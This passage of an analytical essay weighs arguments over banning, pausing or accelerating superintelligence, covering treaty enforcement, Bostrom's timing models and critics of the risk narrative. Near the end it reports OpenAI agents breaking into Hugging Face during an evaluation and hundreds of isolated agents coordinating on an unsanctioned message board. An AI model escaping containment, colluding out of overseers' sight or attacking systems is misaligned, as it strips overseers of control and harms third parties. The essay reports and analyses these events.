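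Like Bostrom, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers must get the aims right the first time, because they could not correct a system able to defeat them. It compares this to a space probe, which has to work when engineers can no longer repair it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's conclusion as people losing control of the machine by default.

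In 2008, Yudkowsky still hoped that a careful group would choose a method it understood. The industry chose neural networks instead, and he no longer thinks any company can make up for that by being careful.

The sucralose example shows that training can produce aims developers did not want. It is much weaker evidence that this will nearly always happen, or that the result will nearly always be fatal. Amodei thinks developers can make the risk very small, and neither side has a way to measure it. But the case for a ban doesn't need near certainty. Many researchers put the chance of extinction from AI closer to one in ten, and someone who accepts that figure could still think it far too great a risk to take. The time available for safety work also matters. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given shortly before the book came out, Aaron Scher objected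 that a plan to race ahead and beat China might leave American companies only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Researchers might need far longer.

Jacob Coxon came to distrust the companies' care while working for them. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026).

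The Anthropic researcher resigned mainly because of recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He expected it to produce systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight" but could also hack anything and acquire real power. He thought the two companies cared most about beating each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also asked other staff to rethink their work.

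Anthropic's founders had argued that people with fears like Coxon's should be working at the frontier, but Coxon decided that he should not be there. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still have misjudged the risk. According to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment shared some of his concern and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligence. The admission supports Coxon's view of the science, but it doesn't settle whether a worried researcher does more good by quitting or by staying, since Anthropic will train its next model either way.

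### Whether restraint is hopeless

The older writers each gave only a few sentences to the claim that abstention was impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why people who feared extinction found those sentences so convincing. If someone is about to build a machine that will seize control of the world and annihilate humanity, one response is to build a harmless machine that seizes control first. Another is to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Grace thought the second response was basic and obvious enough to deserve consideration, and that her colleagues had barely considered it.

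She was especially struck that alignment researchers were eager to make enormous efforts on enormous technical problems, yet many of them treated enormous political problems as a reason to give up. In his notes on the essay, Matuschak contrasts people's willingness to propose creating a god with their timidity about slowing down.

Grace also listed technologies that people have held back despite their value, including human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. These cases count against Vinge's claim that somebody will always build a technology if its advantages are compelling. They are less useful for forecasting AI, because none of them offered companies or armies benefits as large or as immediate.

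Developers most often reply, as Amodei does, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, answered that one side can pull ahead and win a normal arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the long essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, similarly argues that AGI would absorb its owners' power rather than add to it. If so, dictators have as much reason as democracies not to build it.

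This answers a developer who fears losing control of superintelligence but wants to build it anyway to keep ahead of China, but not a government that expects to stay in control. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to sign a treaty and comply with it once their leaders understand that they and their families would otherwise die, but they can't guarantee that leaders will believe them.

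Some developers have moved towards the ban's supporters. In early 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to statements collected by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither asked for a ban, and in November Amodei still called a halt both undesirable and infeasible. But for anyone who would stop if others did, the disagreement is largely about whether countries could check that others had stopped.

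### Enforcing a ban

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that giving up a technology required unanimity, which he considered impossible. He now believes that governments could enforce a ban because of the hardware AI needs. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, he, Soares and their advisers offer a first draft of how to do it, and they say nobody should treat it as authoritative.

They would begin with chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, the most important being TSMC in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines that the most advanced factories need. That machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect that even a technologically advanced country would take more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain. Governments could therefore stop production by watching a few suppliers, most of them in countries friendly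 to the United States.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies already own. The largest datacentres in 2025 held hundreds of thousands of them, and each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Satellites can detect the buildings, their heat and the power lines that feed them. A government might hide a datacentre inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but the authors calculate that running 10,000 advanced chips would take roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take twenty. They think states could find every relevant site as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

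With inspections, rival governments would not have to trust one another. Scher compares the inspections to those under the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals and let each other verify the cuts. The group's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group concedes that the numerical limits in its draft are guesses.

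Algorithms are harder to control than chips, since better algorithms let a developer do more with less hardware. The authors estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people can improve them, and would make it illegal to do or publish some kinds of research. They admit that a few scientists would carry on, more slowly and without respectable colleagues. They also admit that control could become especially difficult if AI systems start to do the research, because such systems would be easy to copy. OpenAI now focuses its research on building such systems. The plan assumes that governments act soon, and it was more plausible when it was written than it is at the end of 2026.

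A common objection to pausing is that chips and methods would keep improving, so whoever resumed training would make a sudden and dangerous leap. Yudkowsky and Soares have largely answered this objection by proposing to stop chip production and algorithmic research as well. A ban that only stopped companies from training larger models would not solve the problem.

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if a country refuses to comply with a moratorium, governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. Bombing a nuclear power's datacentres could itself start a catastrophe. Taking that risk makes sense only if superintelligence is about as certain to kill everyone as he thinks, and most supporters of a ban don't claim to be that certain.

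### A ban until when

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives its full text, which is one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it:

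1. a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. public support, which the Statement calls "strong public buy-in".

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the statement, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. Prince Harry, Meghan and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day.

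One signatory, writing in Asia Times, distinguished the Statement from the institute's 2023 letter, which had asked for a pause of at least six months. The proposed ban has no end date, but it would end if certain conditions were met. The institute also said that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. A signatory can therefore want superintelligence eventually and reject only the companies' claim that they are entitled to try to build it now.

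The first condition is hard to meet, because a broad consensus would probably have to include eminent sceptics such as Hinton and Bengio, and the Statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached it. The second would let the public refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. In polling that a commenter quoted under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64 per cent of respondents wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. These answers show that companies lack public consent for their present course, but they are weaker evidence of what people would choose if they knew how long the proof might take.

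Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026, when he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Perrigo (2026) found in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers had a similar bill. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and started to review models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

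The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly. Its definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include what most developers call AGI. The definition also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator who read the first part strictly might apply it to models that companies already sell.

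Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He agrees with his employer that the technology holds both promise and peril, but draws the opposite conclusion about whether to build it.

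The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the summary includes no test for lifting it. Sanders's own reasons are more conditional. In a Senate speech on 2 December, quoted in Faisal's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (2026), he said he was "not a Luddite" and that AI under democratic control could benefit health care and science. He would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. This position could allow a superintelligence that people can control, but Congress would have to repeal or amend the law before anyone could build one.

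Sanders answers the objection about China by noting that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. His bill would make such agreements a goal of American foreign policy, backed by export controls, but the pause at home would not depend on them. Roll Call reports that some people in the industry object to pausing before such agreements are in place. Casar replied that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk. He is right that voluntary promises are a poor substitute for law, but he does not explain what the United States should do if it pauses and China carries on.

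According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), the bill has not moved since it reached a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Trump opposes such controls and could veto the bill.

### The benefits in the meantime

Developers also reply that a ban would deprive people of the cures and prosperity that superintelligence could bring. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "now or never" is a false choice, and that humanity can take the time to do the job properly. Malo Bourgon, who runs their institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could steer it, because most of the greatest improvements in human welfare have come from applying intelligence to new technology.

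Waiting to build superintelligence could deny a cure to people who are dying now. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence would kill the same people. They recommend faster work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, narrow AI systems for medicine, and preserving the brains of people who die so that later doctors might revive them. They also point out that nobody has asked the sick whether they would put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure.

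Some of these alternatives are more realistic than others. Gene therapy already works for some diseases, but nobody has revived a person from a preserved brain. Narrow medical AI is promising, but it would complicate the authors' plan for enforcing a ban. Because they don't know at what point AI becomes dangerous, they say a ban would essentially mean stopping all AI research and development, probably for decades. Medical systems would then need an exemption, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used it to build something more general. Sanders and Casar's bill would avoid part of this difficulty by leaving less advanced systems alone. Casar said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring.

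The argument that superintelligence would kill the same patients who would die during a delay holds only if disaster is close to certain. If the chance of disaster is one in ten, a ban might save everyone in one case out of ten, but in the other nine, patients whom superintelligence could have cured would die waiting.

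## The view that delay costs more than the danger

If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each year of delay means losing people it could have saved, and some writers think this loss outweighs the danger of building it. Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to publicise that danger, developed the strongest version of this argument in 2026.

A simplified calculation illustrates the argument. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, die each year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and an unsafe one would kill everyone at once. Anyone who counts only people now alive should then wait a year only if the extra safety work cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a 10 per cent risk would justify waiting at most about 14 years, even if the wait removed the risk entirely.

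The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay is smaller when the danger is very great, because superintelligence would save the people who would otherwise die that year only if it goes well. At a 90 per cent risk, launching now would save only a tenth of them on average, so a cut of less than 0.1 percentage points would justify the delay. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is close to certain, can give these deaths little weight without contradicting themselves.

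### Bostrom's break-even risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares lengths of life instead of counting deaths. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient might die in surgery, but will soon die of the disease without it. He thinks it is a mistake to compare AI development to Russian roulette.

Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. The second figure comes from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who die at a rate of about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that rate for ever would live for 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching at once gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching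 if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The break-even risk is so high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also treats a small chance of a very long life as equal to a good chance of an ordinary one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and he allows for this later in the paper.

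### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between now and never, since they could launch superintelligence later, when they know how to make it safer. Bostrom's next model therefore includes time. People die at a steady rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one, while safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the added safety is worth more than the lives lost. That stops being true when the risk has fallen to

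(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk declines. (If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the formula gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
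| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

When safety work goes quickly, a short wait is enough. When it makes hardly any progress, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is better to launch at once, unless the risk is extremely high. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate, but even then the remaining risk can be high. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should wait more than nine years and then launch with a nearly one in five chance that everyone dies.

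Assuming a steady death rate overstates the harm of a short delay. A rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year. The true share is less than a third of that, because most people die old. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the risk at which to launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent in the same example. That rate is too low for a delay of several decades, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it suits a delay of a few years much better than Bostrom's does.

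Many people also care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If each year is worth 3 per cent less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years about 18. This discounting lowers the break-even risk for launching now instead of never from 97 to 44 per cent, and lengthens the 9.4-year wait in the table to 11.3 years.

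A better quality of life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the wait. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. The effect is limited because a better future also gives people more reason to improve their chance of reaching it. In the same example, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 per cent. A large enough improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

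Bostrom describes a doubling in quality of life as a small difference, but one of the studies he cites suggests that some people would value better health at much less than that. More than two-thirds of the hospital patients in one group, all aged 80 or over, would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. For them, a year in excellent health was worth at most about 9 per cent more than the year they expected. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value staying alive, and he expects superintelligence to improve much more than health. Still, these patients were reluctant to give up even a little time for a better life, and Bostrom is considering a much larger gamble.

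His last adjustment accounts for people's dislike of gambles like the coin toss by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from research in health economics. This lengthens the optimal delays, but most remain fairly short.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they can build AGI, then be ready to pause before they deploy it widely.

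Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once AGI exists, because researchers can then look for weaknesses in the real system, try out controls on it and use it to help with the research. Before then, they can study only its forerunners. He imagines very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and a slowdown once researchers have solved the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, people should hurry through the stage before AGI to reach the productive period sooner.

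The length of the pause should depend on what researchers learn. Bostrom simulates a series of safety tests in which a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. Such tests can reveal that a system is very dangerous, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still help because people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

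Scott Alexander made a similar case on OpenAI's behalf in 2023, suggesting that careful developers might save their lead for the moment when safety work would help most. Both arguments assume that developers can study a powerful system before it becomes dangerous. But a system can do harm while its makers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The pause would also come just when the system was most valuable to its owner.

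Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He admits such leads currently last only a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he fears it might move the work into military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. The fear of a permanent ban is reasonable, since Sanders and Casar's bill contains no test for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire and says his analysis does not, by itself, support any particular policy.

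One of Bostrom's examples helps the case for improving medicine first, because it shows that the case for speed weakens with every treatment people can develop without superintelligence. If everyone became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI, most people living today could expect to be alive in 50 years. A 50-year delay would then be no worse for them than a delay of less than 10 years is now. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

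### Why his answer changed

In 2003, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. He was taking the impersonal view, which includes future people. In 2026 he counts only people who already exist, and his models usually favour a delay of a few years at most.

Bostrom's position is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, which had already said that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds an attempt to calculate how much speed. When he posted it online, Bostrom said he had meant to analyse the impersonal view as well but had put it off for future work, "which might never get done".

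In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to support acceleration in general and forget how much the calculation leaves out. Bostrom's figures are based on the person-affecting view, in which only existing people matter. He replied that he would not argue for this view as the correct one, and that it might be one part of a more plausible, complex view.

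### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's case depends mostly on longer lives, but AI company leaders also promise great wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, examines how much danger that wealth could justify. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

Jones supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years. He also supposes that each year of using the AI brings a 1 per cent risk of human extinction, a figure he says he made up to illustrate the trade-off.

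His rule compares the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, with the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, by standard estimates, and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Because 6 is less than 10, it makes sense to start using the AI. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for another dollar, so the value of a year of life rises. They should stop using the AI when that value reaches 10 years of consumption.

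How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under what economists call log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people when their consumption doubles. The value of life then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to one in three. If an extra dollar is instead worth only a quarter as much when consumption doubles, the value of life reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57 per cent. People should then stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4 per cent.

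A small change in the annual risk can matter just as much. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all.

In a second version of the model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk they should accept in return for 10 per cent growth, for infinite consumption straight away, or for 10 per cent growth combined with a halving of the death rate:

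| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a person's life. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more. Jones writes that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change a person's chance of dying. If he is right, Amodei's hopes for medicine are a much better reason to accept danger than Altman's promises of abundance, which don't justify much of it.

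Jones also found that caring more about the distant future does not always favour caution. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because future generations would live longer too. Jones's model compares only adopting the AI now with never adopting it, so refusing it means that every future generation misses out on the longer lives. This result need not contradict Bostrom's 2003 conclusion, because Bostrom was considering a delay, after which people could still have longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait for as long as safety work can lower the risk.

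### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, and some cite the deaths that delay would cause without calculating how much danger the delay would avoid. The investor Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of this position, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Fortune's writer asked about the lives that AI might end.

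Slowing AI down causes deaths and gains nothing if AI poses no serious danger. But if the danger is real, speeding up may cause deaths too, so somebody has to compare the two losses, as Bostrom does. The accusation of murder assumes that this comparison favours speed.

In Washington, the main arguments against a mandatory slowdown in 2026 have been different. David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and chairs the president's council of science advisers. He said fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He doesn't mind if companies choose to slow down, but he opposes making them seek approval for their models. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his view that market pressure and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for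 harm their products cause, already keep companies in check. Liability could discourage many kinds of carelessness, but it could not be enforced after human extinction.

Trump opposed a slowdown because of rivalry, as in his remark to the United Nations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he rejected one in September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked the industry to slow down. Someone could accept either man's argument without believing that AI will cure diseases. Both men favor much the same policy as Andreessen, but evidence about future medicine would do little to change their minds.

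### Who counts and who decides

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, but the timing paper appalled him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He thinks considering only existing people lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation.

Giving even modest weight to future generations makes delay much easier to justify. Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later lives. In the simplified example, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.075 percentage points, instead of the 0.75 points required before. A ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.75 points, which seems a modest aim for a decade of research.

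Even people who care about future generations should not wait for ever, because some other catastrophe could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed those dangers against the danger of launching AGI. In his model, people should launch once another year of safety work would lower the risk from AGI by less than the year's risk of some other existential catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that larger risks would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival, which is worrying if such people control the launch.

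Another objection is that the benefits are assumed. Nobody has shown that superintelligence could halt ageing, let alone do so for everyone alive. In the simplified example, if it prevented only half of all deaths, the required cut in risk would fall to about 0.38 points. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Yet in his models, a successful superintelligence lowers the death rate immediately. He expects it to be far better at medicine than those earlier systems, but its treatments would still have to reach the same patients.

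Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Jones's models treat the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equal to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel the two are morally different, and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk.

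The comparison with surgery fails most clearly on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but it explains why people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A majority vote would protect people from a gamble they reject, but it would also let the young and healthy choose a delay that many of the old and sick would not survive.

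## The view that the argument serves the developers' interests

Anthropic's founders, the supporters of a ban and the accelerationists all treat superintelligence as a real prospect that would matter more than any earlier invention. Other critics reject this assumption. Some ask where it came from and who gains from it, and others deny that the technology can do what these groups expect. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote after Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in that a panic of this kind now seems to happen at least once a year. In his view, the panic and the utopian hype both misdirect public concern and derail policy.

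### Gebru and Torres on ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known ideological critique in 2024. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction to the paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was later president of the British Eugenics Society.

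Critics argue that hope and fear both lead people to treat building AGI as necessary. People who expect utopia want to build it, while people who expect extinction want somebody careful to build it first. This is a fair description of the promise-and-peril argument, and the early history of the companies partly supports it. Legg cited Good and Yudkowsky, Altman recommended Bostrom, and DeepMind met its first major investor through the Singularity Institute's conference.

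If this ideology drove the race, developers who don't share it should have cared much less about AGI than they plainly did by 2026. Zuckerberg promises superintelligence but hardly mentions humanity's distant future, and the Chinese company DeepSeek also gives AGI as its goal. Money and national rivalry could probably sustain the race without longtermists. The ideology is also a poor predictor of what its adherents will do, since Yudkowsky, a leading figure in several of the seven movements, now wants a worldwide ban. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The ideology probably explains why the first companies started better than it explains why the present ones continue.

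A eugenic ancestry would be a good reason to examine whose idea of a better future the companies are pursuing, but it would not show whether a machine can cure cancer or escape control. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on ancestry. They argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system meant to do everything. They recommend building systems with defined purposes instead. Suleyman similarly proposed a limited, "humanist" superintelligence.

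### Hao and the AI Now Institute on power

The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She argues that they take other people's data, labour and natural resources and justify this with a civilising mission, which for OpenAI is to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Her examples include Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text for a few dollars an hour so that OpenAI could filter it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argued in a 2025 report that the promise of AGI shuts down other arguments, because a concern such as a town's complaint about a datacentre looks petty beside a cure for cancer or the end of the world.

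Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes talk of superintelligence as a "sophisticated apparatus of power" that turns questions about lost jobs, biased algorithms and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles, and calls this "neither accidental nor benign".

There is good evidence that the story attracts capital and talent, including the OpenAI founders' own letters about recruiting. Quartz read Amodei's long essay on AI's dangers, published in January 2026, as a pitch for Anthropic as the only company "worrying out loud", and noted that Claude received an update the same day. The timing is weak evidence, because AI companies update their products constantly. Quartz also allowed that the warning might be sincere. Amodei himself described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap that makes restraint difficult, for Anthropic as well as for everyone else.

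The evidence that the story distracts people from present harms is weaker. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. The result may not hold in legislatures, where time is scarce. But Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on datacentres and a ban on superintelligence, so at least one politician is pursuing both concerns.

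If the companies invented the danger to gain power, the warnings should come mainly from people who profit from them. I. J. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had no AI company to promote when they wrote their warnings. Hinton and Bengio signed a call for a ban, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) says he thinks that journalists and researchers uncritically accepted an industry-led story about the break-in, and that OpenAI's agents were not "hacking" but following a logical path that poor restrictions had left open. However, much of the evidence comes from the independent evaluator METR. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined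 the attack. Poor restrictions help explain how the agents got out, but that does not mean OpenAI invented the attack for publicity.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on exaggeration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people have exaggerated both the promise and the peril of AI, a criticism that does not depend on the developers' motives. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they object that both utopians and doomsayers treat it as "akin to a separate species".

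Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventions reach people in stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws change around them. Each stage can only go so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the case in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter named after the essay. They pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

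They argue that society has many chances to influence both the benefits and the harms of AI, because both arise when people deploy it. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. People owe their power more to their tools than to their biology, and those tools now include AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and skilled people who also have AI. They also think people can control advanced systems without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, the first two premises of the promise-and-peril argument are false, nobody needs to race to build superintelligence carefully, and a drastic ban would do more harm than good.

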